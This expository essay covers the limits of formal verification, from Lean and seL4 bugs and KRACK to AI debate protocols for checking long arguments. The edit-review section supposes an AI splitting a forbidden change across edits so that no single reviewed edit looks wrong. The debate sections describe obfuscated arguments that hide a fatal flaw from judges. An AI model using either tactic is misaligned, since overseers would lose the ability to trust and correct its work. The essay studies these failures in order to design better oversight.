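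The application code's clean record is also only weak evidence for the value of the proofs. Lean programmers don't manage memory by hand, so a Lean version of zlib without theorems would probably have avoided most memory errors too. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed" and credited features of the Lean language.

### One function with two answers

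Some functions in Lean have a logical definition, which proofs use, and separate compiled code, which runs when someone executes the program. The two are supposed to give the same results, but they did not for a function used in the nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits, a security company.

1. The function extracts part of a text. The proof asks it for one byte at an astronomically large position, far beyond the end of the text.
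2. According to the logical definition, the result is an empty text.
3. The compiled code returns the whole original text. A Lean command called *native_decide* runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom.
4. An empty text therefore equals a text that isn't empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try a new way of reviewing code. Anyone who listed the false proof's axioms would notice the problem, and Comparator would reject the proof if set to permit only Lean's three standard axioms.

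The mismatch is more worrying than the false proof. If a programmer proved something about a program that used this function, then compiled and ran the program, the proof would be valid for the logical definition, but the computer would run different code. The proof would not depend on any extra axiom that could alert someone to the difference. The two versions disagreed only for enormous positions, which an ordinary program would rarely use, but an attacker might supply one deliberately.

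The compiled code could also read memory that the program had already freed. Lean's developers fixed that fault about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch within five days. The Lean Language Reference lists both fixes in its release notes for version 4.34.0.

### Bugs in other verified systems

People tell these stories because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often verified software fails. Two older studies searched more systematically.

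In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. In systems like these, several computers keep copies of the same data, and a *protocol* sets out how they keep the copies consistent when machines crash or messages go missing.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
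|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar example tested a condition that was always true |
| Protocols | 0 | |

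The researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none in the verified systems, which is impressive because they found that even mature unverified systems have many. Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from a wrong assumption about the network or the operating system. Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that let the network lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data.

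One of the 11 bugs is harder to classify. Verdi's developers had verified a function in Coq and used a tool to translate it into the programming language OCaml. The function calls itself once for each entry in a log, and every unfinished call takes up some memory. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory on the server that was helping it catch up, and that server crashed. Fonseca and colleagues blame the runtime, but the code that crashed came from the verified part. The proof didn't rule out the crash because Coq's logic doesn't account for the memory these calls use.

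In the second study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, the verified compiler, they found six that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that first processes the C program. One made −1 ≤ 1 evaluate to false because the compiled code did not treat −1 as negative. CompCert's main developer responded by verifying more of the part that contained the bugs.

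Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, so the number can't be below −32,768. The model didn't include this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. CompCert's proof had therefore covered an instruction that the processor doesn't have. No harm was done, because the assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected it.

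In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. This is nearly right, but Verdi's crash and the PowerPC instruction are partial exceptions, because in both cases the verified code depended on the machine having fewer limits than it really had.

### Timing, Spectre and Rowhammer

The usual model of a processor also leaves out how long each instruction takes. It describes only what the instruction does to the memory and registers, so a proof based on it can't rule out a leak through timing.

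*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how such a leak can pass information between two programs that share no memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast store. Suppose a Trojan program has access to a secret and is designed to send it to a spy program on the same computer. To send a 1, the Trojan reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. The spy then times a read of its own data, and a slow read means 1.

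seL4 has a proof that secrets don't leak between programs, but the proof doesn't cover timing. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the hardware model is known to omit some ways for information to travel.

Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018, uses the same kind of leak to get around a safety check. Suppose a program reads *a*[*i*] only after checking that *i* < *n*, and someone has proved that it never reads outside the array. To save time, a processor often guesses the result of such a check and runs ahead. If an attacker supplies an *i* that is too large, the processor may guess that the check will succeed, read a secret from outside the array and start computing with it. The processor cancels this work when it finds the guess was wrong, but traces remain in the cache, and the attacker can recover the secret by timing memory accesses. The proof doesn't rule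 this out because its model of the program's execution doesn't include reads made on a wrong guess.

Rowhammer makes the usual model false, not just incomplete. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The usual model assumes that reading memory never changes it, so a proof that one program can't alter another's data would give no protection against an attacker who flips the right bit.

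Researchers can add some of these effects to the model. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 enforces *time protection*. This means the operating system must either give each program its own part of the cache or clear the cache before switching programs. It must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the time spent clearing the cache could otherwise reveal information.

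Software can't do all of this alone. Earlier tests showed that x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing some of the relevant hardware, so the operating system could not close some leaks, whatever anyone proved about it. The group has since worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V processor that has the missing features.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no model could be detailed enough, because a mathematical proof can't establish how a physical machine will behave. His article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, provoked many angry letters. In a 1989 article, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise discusses a summary of Fetzer's argument. Fetzer accepted the summary with the qualification that its first step describes what supporters of verification believe.

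1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
2. This is possible for an algorithm, which is abstract, but not for a program running on a computer. A computer is a physical system, and people can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. People therefore have little to gain, and much to lose, from pursuing such guarantees.

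Fetzer mainly criticized Hoare, who had written that one could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise also quoted Hoare's sentence, but the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that he had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that these words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either the real machine or a mathematical description of it.

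Fetzer's second step is correct. A proof that binary search works does not show that any particular computer will carry it out correctly. But the third step doesn't follow, because a method can be very useful without giving certainty. Barwise observes that the same reasoning would count against all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will hold is also proving something about a model. Barwise thinks models of computers are better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work.

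Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. De Moura's "Not tested. Proved." comes close to that claim, although he mentions on the same slide that lean-zip had already passed a test suite.

The best reply to Fetzer is that a proof reduces what people have to doubt to a short list of assumptions, which they can check in other ways. The published list for seL4 includes the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory don't misbehave. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read all that code in about eight hours, although the assembly code would take longer. On some processors, the compiler is no longer on the list, because a separate tool checks its output.

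seL4's developers also run tests, according to Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof and whom Paulson consulted. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the unverified versions of seL4, and the system's speed. They test some verified code too, to confirm that it does what they intended.

Fonseca and colleagues tried this approach on the distributed systems. Their tests ignore the verified code and check its connections to everything else, which are typically a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers designed them after finding those bugs, so the result doesn't predict how many unknown bugs the tests would catch, but it does show that testers can find serious faults by concentrating on a small part of a system.

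A short list of assumptions can still leave a lot of doubt. "The hardware works correctly" is one item on seL4's list, but it covers a chip with millions or billions of transistors, and Rowhammer violates it. Testing an assumption, like testing a program, can miss a failure that occurs only under conditions nobody would think to try. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

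Many verified programs also rely on the same assumptions. A bug in one function of Lean's runtime put every Lean 4 program that used the function at risk, however good the program's own proofs were. But a weekend of testing one compression library led to a repair that would benefit all of these programs, because they share the function.

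## Correct parts that form an incorrect whole

A programmer can combine proofs about functions because a caller waits for each function to return and then relies on its contract. Proofs about programs that run at the same time are harder to combine. Each program may depend on the others throughout its run, so its proof has to make assumptions about them, and those assumptions can be false or circular.

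### Promises that depend on other promises

Suppose one program divides by numbers that another program sends it. The first never crashes, provided the second never sends 0. One person can prove this without reading the second program, and another can prove that the second never sends 0.

This way of combining proofs is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩ to mean that any system that contains component *M* and satisfies assumption *A* also satisfies property *P*. The simplest rule has two premises.

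1. ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩: the first component guarantees *P*, provided *A* holds.
2. ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩: the second component guarantees *A*, whatever surrounds it.

The conclusion is that *M*₁ and *M*₂ together satisfy *P*. The combined system contains *M*₂, so it satisfies *A*. It also contains *M*₁, so it satisfies *P*.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for a rule of this kind, whenever the combination satisfies *P*, some assumption makes both premises true. But the proof uses all of *M*₂ as the assumption, so verifying *M*₁ this way would require studying all of *M*₂. The rule saves work only if someone finds a short assumption, such as "never sends 0".

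Each component's specification also has to be exact. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which language models summarise each component in English and reason from the summaries. If a summary leaves out a condition, combining it with other summaries can make the error worse.

### When circular promises work

Often each component's guarantee holds only if the other's does. Whether it is valid to combine them then depends on the kind of property guaranteed. A *safety* property requires that nothing bad ever happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the good thing might still happen later.

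Two processes, A and B, each wait for a number from the other, add 2 and send back the result. Each has a safety guarantee that it sends only even numbers, provided it has received only even numbers. The guarantees depend on each other, but together they ensure that neither process ever sends an odd number. If one did, the first odd number sent would have been made by adding 2 to a number received earlier. That earlier number would also have been odd, which is a contradiction. This argument is an induction on time, and it still works if a user starts the exchange by giving A the number 0.

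This circular reasoning works only because each guarantee depends on what the other process did *earlier*. Suppose two wires copy each other with no delay, and each is guaranteed to carry 0 now if the other carries 0 now. Both guarantees would hold even if both wires carried 1 forever, so they don't prove that either wire ever carries 0.

The two processes can also each have a liveness guarantee that the process will eventually send a number, provided it eventually receives one. Both guarantees hold, but if no user starts the exchange, A and B wait for each other and neither ever sends anything. The induction doesn't help, because there is no first moment at which something goes wrong. The functions *f* and *g*, each of which returned whatever the other returned, had the same fault.

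A proof of liveness must show that every chain of dependencies ends. If a user gives A a number, A's first message depends only on the user, B's first depends on A's first, and A's second depends on B's first, so each message depends on only finitely many others. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits this approach to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli and notes that Kenneth McMillan later found a rule that allows some circular reasoning about liveness.

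### A limit that every part respects

Three programs share a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and each has a proof that it never uses more than 3. If all three reach their maximum at once, they need 9 gigabytes, and one of them fails even though each has stayed within its proven limit.

The assume-guarantee rule would reveal the problem if each proof stated what its program needed from the others. A program is certain to get 3 gigabytes only if the other two together use at most 5, but their proofs guarantee only that they use at most 6. The problem goes unnoticed when the proofs assume that memory never runs out.

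One fix is to give each program a smaller share, say 2.6 gigabytes, and prove that it never uses more. This wastes memory if the programs need memory at different times, and adding a fourth program means changing every share. Another fix is to add a manager that grants a request for memory only if the total stays within 8 gigabytes. The limit then holds whatever the programs do, and the only proof needed is that the manager enforces it.

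But the manager can cause a liveness failure. Suppose two larger programs each need 6 gigabytes to finish. Each has been given 3 and asks for 3 more. Only 2 are free, so the manager refuses both requests, and each program waits forever for memory the other holds. The manager could prevent this by asking for each program's total in advance and running the two one after the other, which would be slower.

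### Secrets, which no single run reveals

A complete run of a program is enough to determine whether that run satisfied a given safety or liveness property, but not whether the program leaked a secret. Suppose a program's secret bit is 1 and the program prints 1. Whether it leaked the bit depends on what it could have printed if the bit had been 0.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a property of the whole set of runs a system can produce. A limit on average response time over all runs is an example, because one slow run doesn't show that the average is too high.

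Refinement, the method behind the seL4 proof, requires the specification to allow everything the program does, but it doesn't always preserve hyperproperties. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, the specification lets a program print 0, 1 or the secret bit, and leaves the choice open. An observer who sees 1 can't rule out either value of the secret. A program that always prints the secret is a valid refinement, because the specification allows each of its runs, yet it leaks the secret every time.

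Refinement only removes possible runs of a program. This preserves safety properties, because if every run was good before, the remaining ones are too. But it can break secrecy, which may depend on runs that the programmer removed.

A stricter specification avoids this by requiring the public inputs alone to determine the public outputs. A program violates it only if two runs have the same public inputs but different public outputs, and removing runs can't create such a pair. One can prove that a program meets the specification with an invariant about two copies of the program running side by side with different secrets. But the specification also forbids harmless randomness, such as printing the result of a coin toss unrelated to the secret.

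In the 1980s, the American computer scientist Daryl McCullough discovered that secrecy can also fail when two secure systems are connected.

- Part A holds the secret bit *h*. It picks a random bit *r* and sends it privately to B. B privately sends back a bit *s*, and A then announces publicly whether *h* + *r* + *s* is odd or even.
- Part B receives *r*, picks a random bit *s*, sends it privately to A, and announces publicly whether *r* + *s* is odd or even.

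Each part is secure on its own, in the sense that every public announcement is possible with every combination of private inputs. A can make its total odd or even by choosing *r*, whatever *h* and *s* are. B can do the same by choosing *s*, whatever *r* is. But when the two are connected, anyone can compare their announcements to learn *h*, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ.

The leak depends on B sending *s* back to A. If B sent *s* elsewhere, A would announce whether *h* + *r* was odd, and comparing the announcements would reveal only whether *h* + *s* was odd, which is random. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, proved that this kind of security is preserved when two systems run side by side or when one feeds its output to the other, but not in general when there is feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference,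 the standard formal version of secrecy, is preserved when systems are combined without feedback.

Some stronger properties still hold when systems are connected in a feedback loop. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness. McLean offers a simpler one, separability, but under it public events cannot affect secret ones, so a system that satisfied it could not record public activity in a secret audit log.

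The properties that common verification tools enforce don't necessarily hold when programs are combined. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs can each meet the condition enforced by tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

### Two proofs and the attack on Wi-Fi

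WPA2 is a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks. One part of it, the *four-way handshake*, lets a device and an access point, such as a home router, agree on a key. The other part uses the key to encrypt data. Researchers had proved both parts secure, but in 2017 *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, showed how to break the combination with an attack known as KRACK.

The encryption combines each message with a stream of digits computed from the key and a counter. The counter goes up by one for each message and must never repeat a value with the same key. Suppose the stream's digit is 7, and the device encrypts a digit by adding 7 and keeping the last digit of the sum. It encrypts 3 as 0. If it reuses the counter value, it adds 7 again and encrypts 5 as 2. An eavesdropper who knows that the first digit was 3 can work out that the second was 5, because the encrypted digits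 also differ by 2. WPA2 uses bits instead of decimal digits, but repeating a counter value has the same effect.

The attacker needs to be within range and able to block messages between the device and the access point.

1. The access point sends the third of the four handshake messages. The device installs the key, sets the counter to 0 and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The device, which considers the handshake complete, begins to send encrypted data.
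3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets the counter to 0. It then encrypts new data with counter values it has already used.

Both proofs were still correct. The handshake's proof showed that the key stayed secret and that each side knew who it was talking to, and the attack didn't change either. The encryption's proof showed that it was secure as long as no counter value repeated. In assume-guarantee terms, the second premise was missing, since nobody had proved that the handshake kept the counter from repeating. They hadn't because the model of the handshake didn't include installing the key.

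The first official repair also failed because of an interaction between parts. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it by combining ordinary handshake messages with messages from a power-saving feature. This combination made a device install a new key for group messages and then go back to an older one.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, put the handshakes, the power-saving feature and the encryption into a single model. They had to drop the usual assumption that encryption is perfect so that the attacker in the model could exploit a repeated counter. The model reproduced the KRACK attacks when it left out the repairs to WPA2. With certain later repairs included, they used the proof tool Tamarin to show that the keys stay secret. But combining the parts in one model gave up the main advantage of assume-guarantee reasoning,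 which is that people can study one part at a time. They saw "little hope for modular reasoning" about WPA2 because its parts share counters and interact in ways that are hard to predict.

### Approving an AI's changes one at a time

Someone who reviews an AI system's edits one by one also reasons by induction. They conclude that the program is still fine after a thousand edits because it was fine at the start and each edit left it fine. This reasoning is valid only if "fine" means the same thing at every step and includes everything that matters.

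Suppose a website answers requests in 200 milliseconds, and its owners want it to always answer within a second. The tests check the answers but not how long they take. If each of a thousand edits adds one millisecond, every edit passes, but the website then takes 1.2 seconds. Comparing each version's speed with the previous version's wouldn't necessarily help, because if the test allowed a 1% slowdown per edit, the website could take about 21,000 times as long after a thousand edits.

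The damage can also come from just two edits. Suppose edit 12 lets support staff read a log file, which at that point contains nothing private. Edit 700 then writes customers' addresses to the same file to help programmers find a bug. Either edit would be harmless without the other, and a reviewer of edit 700 may not know about edit 12. An AI system could deliberately split a forbidden change in the same way.

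The argument works if the property is stated as an invariant, which here could be "no customer's address is in a file that support staff can read". Someone proves that the original program satisfies the invariant and then accepts only edits proved to preserve it. The invariant then holds after any number of edits, just as a loop invariant holds after any number of iterations. Edit 12 passes this check and edit 700 fails, though edit 12 would have failed if it had come after edit 700. For the website, the invariant is that every request takes at most a second, and the 801st edit is the first to break it.

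This has several costs, apart from the difficulty of thinking of the property in the first place.

Every edit now needs a proof of every invariant. With 20 invariants, a thousand edits need 20,000 proofs. Most would be trivial. Changing the colour of a button, for example, can't put an address in a log. But some invariants involve code throughout the program, as the seL4 developers found when they added a new kind of access right. AI systems can do much of this work. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests models on proofs about systems software written in Rust, found that models working without human help completed between 17% and 94% of the proofs, depending on the model. At the best model's rate, about 60 in every thousand proofs would still need more work, though newer models should do better.

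An invariant can also block the wrong edit. The website's 801st edit is no worse than the 800 before it and may be more useful than most of them, so someone has to decide whether to reject it, speed up older code or relax the limit. Some good edits break an invariant temporarily, such as one that moves the addresses to a new file before another restricts who can read it. The author would have to reorder such edits or combine them into a larger one that is harder to review.

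Finally, each proof must be about the version of the program that its edit is added to. If two AI agents write edits 12 and 700 at the same time, each can prove that its edit preserves the invariant in the old version, which contains neither edit. Both proofs are valid, but the program with both edits can still break the invariant. To prevent this, a *merge queue* adds edits one at a time and checks each against the latest version. If a check took ten minutes, a thousand edits would take nearly a week, however many agents wrote them.

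### Groups of AI agents

Experiments in 2026 found that AI agents can get poor results as a group even when each acts reasonably for its own user. These experiments are only an analogy to the failures above, because nobody had proved anything about the agents and no theorem about verified components applies to them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of agents that each served one user with a single coordinator that served all the users, in 77 scenarios where the users' requests competed for a limited resource. In one set, four users each wanted a change merged before a software release, but there was no time to test all four. The coordinator merged changes worth 92% of the best possible plan's value with Claude Opus 5 and 93% with Claude Sonnet 5. Separate agents that could talk to each other reached 81% and 78%, largely because they didn't merge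 the most valuable changes first. The groups reached 97% when the researchers added a lead agent, told every agent the priorities and had the lead drop the last change.

The gap was larger when up to 16 agents shared a computing budget. With Opus 5, the groups achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As the groups grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The inactive agents resemble the two processes that waited for each other, except that any of these agents could have acted at any time.

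Another set of scenarios, about group orders and bookings, had a problem more like KRACK's. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the ordering agent in at least 94% of the completed runs, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. The group needed the agent to have read the message, not just to have been sent it. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the check.

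Separate agents don't always do worse. In scenarios about booking urgent medical appointments, better instructions raised the Opus 5 groups' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which didn't get those instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that agents' individual choices may reveal little about how well the group performs. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between shared resources to complete eight jobs. Each agent's instructions included a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, they all had different numbers. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers. Agents using a model called Sol chose resource A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 out of 216 times when the group had the same number and 158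 when the numbers differed. But groups with the same number completed 5.12 jobs on average and never all eight, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25 on average, and nine of those 24 groups completed all eight.

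## Checking reasoning that has no exact rules

Most arguments for a decision are not formal proofs. Suppose an AI system advises a health service to pay for a new drug. Its argument might have a thousand steps, such as "this trial was well designed" and "the patients in it resemble ours". No kernel can check these steps, because nobody has written rules for when they are valid. A person or another AI system has to judge each one, and the judgment is only probably right.

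### How errors add up

If each step is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* steps has no errors with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, a chain of ten steps has a 99% chance of being error-free, but a chain of a thousand has only a 37% chance. For 17 million steps, roughly the number of lines of Lean code in Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the chance is less than 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. Raising it to 95% would require an error rate of about one in 330 million. Confirming that a reviewer was that reliable would take about a billion test steps without a mistake.

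The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to come in groups. If an AI system misreads a definition, every step that uses the definition may be wrong. Suppose that 0.1% of the steps in a large set of thousand-step arguments are wrong. At one extreme, one argument in a thousand is wrong at every step and the other 99.9% are sound. At the other extreme, every argument contains exactly one wrong step, so none is sound. Knowing only the error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether the chance of a sound argument is 37%, 0% or 99.9%.

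Hidden premises make the formula too optimistic. The argument for the drug might rest on the unstated assumption that the manufacturer won't raise the price. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the argument has at most an 80% chance of being sound, however carefully people check the thousand steps they can see.

The formula can also be too pessimistic, because some arguments still hold when a few steps are wrong. Suppose the case for the drug is that most of 99 trials support it, and 66 of them appear to. Each of the 66 has an independent 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it worthless. The majority disappears only if at least 17 of them are flawed, which has a chance of less than one in 50 million. If the argument needed all 66 trials to be sound, it would fail about 97% of the time. But if all the trials used the same faulty blood test, that one fault could make them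 all worthless.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to judge arguments too long to read. One AI system splits its claim into smaller claims, and an opponent picks one to attack. The first system then splits that claim, and the two repeat this until the claim is small enough for a person to judge. If the opponent always picks a false claim when there is one, the person has to judge only one small claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

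In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the method on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous statements and changed their meaning later, or made true claims that together gave a false impression. The researchers added rules that dealt with these tricks. For example, a debater could question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, to stop the opponent from changing what an earlier statement meant. But the researchers found no rule that could stop *obfuscated arguments*, in which a fatal error is hidden so well that even an honest expert can't find it.

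Their example from formal logic shows how to build one. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody knows which.

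The debater then defends each claim with two more, using a new uncertain statement each time. There are now four claims, and again exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and a judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time. The simple formula would give this argument a 37% chance of being sound, but the real chance is zero.

An honest critic who can't locate the error in a long argument can say only that one of its claims must be wrong. The judge hears much the same exchange when a dishonest critic says this about a long argument that is correct.

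Both debaters may even be certain that the conclusion is false. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime but may be unable to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. To say which of these ten claims is false, the critic would have to know roughly where a factor is. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because the critic could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes.

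The physics arguments from Barnes's group were harder to dismiss. The group could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions it was studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every claim. Two honest arguments were also long, with about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. This evidence comes from one group's debates, though, and Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

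Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be fairly short or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

One fix is to require the prover, the system defending the answer, to make everything explicit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a three-step protocol.

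1. The prover writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. The critic reads it and either accepts it or points to one step as wrong.
3. A person judges only that step.

There is a proof that if people's judgments are consistent, the honest side in a debate can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgments stays constant. Obfuscation fails because each step is small enough for the critic to predict how a person would judge it, so the critic can check every step.

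The judge has to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of bits the judge must read. For a calculation with 17 million elementary steps, the formula gives about 28 bits, most of which identify the disputed step. Like the 2018 proposal, this result assumes that the debaters can always find the error.

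People's judgments also vary, and the 2023 paper's second protocol accounts for this. In its example, an AI system, the prover, reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. When the prover excludes a study as flawed, it also states the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, people vote on that one question, and the prover wins if about 75% of them agree.

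This protocol must handle small errors that add up. If an argument has *T* steps and the prover shifts each probability by about 1/*T*, no single shift looks wrong, but the conclusion can change substantially. The theorem therefore assumes a number *K* such that, if no probability moves by more than some amount, the conclusion's probability moves by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with *K*². When every step matters, *K* can be as large as *T*, and the debate then needs more judgments than reading the whole argument would. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but a practical version would need a far smaller one.

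A more basic limitation is that the prover has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short even when the version that people could judge is too long to produce. In software, the prover would have to document why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

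*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims, but the opponent, now called an *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one.

1. The prover answers the question and splits the answer into a few smaller claims that support it.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the claims.
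3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new claims. The prover gains points if the new estimates differ from the old one in the predicted direction, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.
5. After several rounds, a person judges the last claim, and the debaters' final scores depend on how far the estimate was from that judgment.

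Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, for an average of zero. Betting that 90% is too high does no better, so the prover can't gain on average from the false claim without knowing which one it is.

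A dishonest estimator could try something similar against a true argument. Suppose the argument depends on all 100 of its claims. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives the conclusion no chance of being true, although the estimate for each claim is wrong by only one percentage point. An honest prover gains very little by correcting such a small error.

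To rule this out, the theorem requires *stability*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing each claim's answer with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. For the argument that needs all 100 claims, *ρ* is 100. When two-thirds of the trials support a drug and the conclusion needs only a majority, *ρ* is about 4, because an estimator would have to cast a lot of doubt on each trial to overturn the result.

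The theorem gives two bounds on the prover's average score. If an honest prover knows the answer to every claim and the argument is stable, its average score is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, some estimator that needs only moderately more computing power limits the prover's average score to 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover that maximises its score should therefore learn to answer correctly.

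The second half doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument loses on average, but so does any true argument that the prover can't put in a stable form. This includes an ordinary mathematical proof, in which one false step can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust an argument that depends on getting every one of many vague judgments right. Barnes and Christiano had written that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough. Both views can be right, because rejecting a delicate argument may be wise even though somebody still has to make the decision without it.

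The theorem's proof builds the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run that procedure. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round. With ten claims per round, that factor is over a billion. The guarantee applies only on average over many questions.

### A limit on every such protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol that is not restricted to averages. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. The critic wins immediately if it shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims. Otherwise, the critic picks one of them at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the process repeats.

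Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 trials support the drug, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false one, without knowing anything about the trials. If the prover had said that 50 of the 99 supported the drug, one false claim could change the result, and the chance of finding it could be as low as 2%.

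With *ρ* = 4 and five levels of claims, each debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer. About 3,000 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it 95% of the time. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion. But if the argument needs every claim to be true, *ρ* is 99, and a single debate may have a 1 in 9.5 billion chance of finding the flaw.

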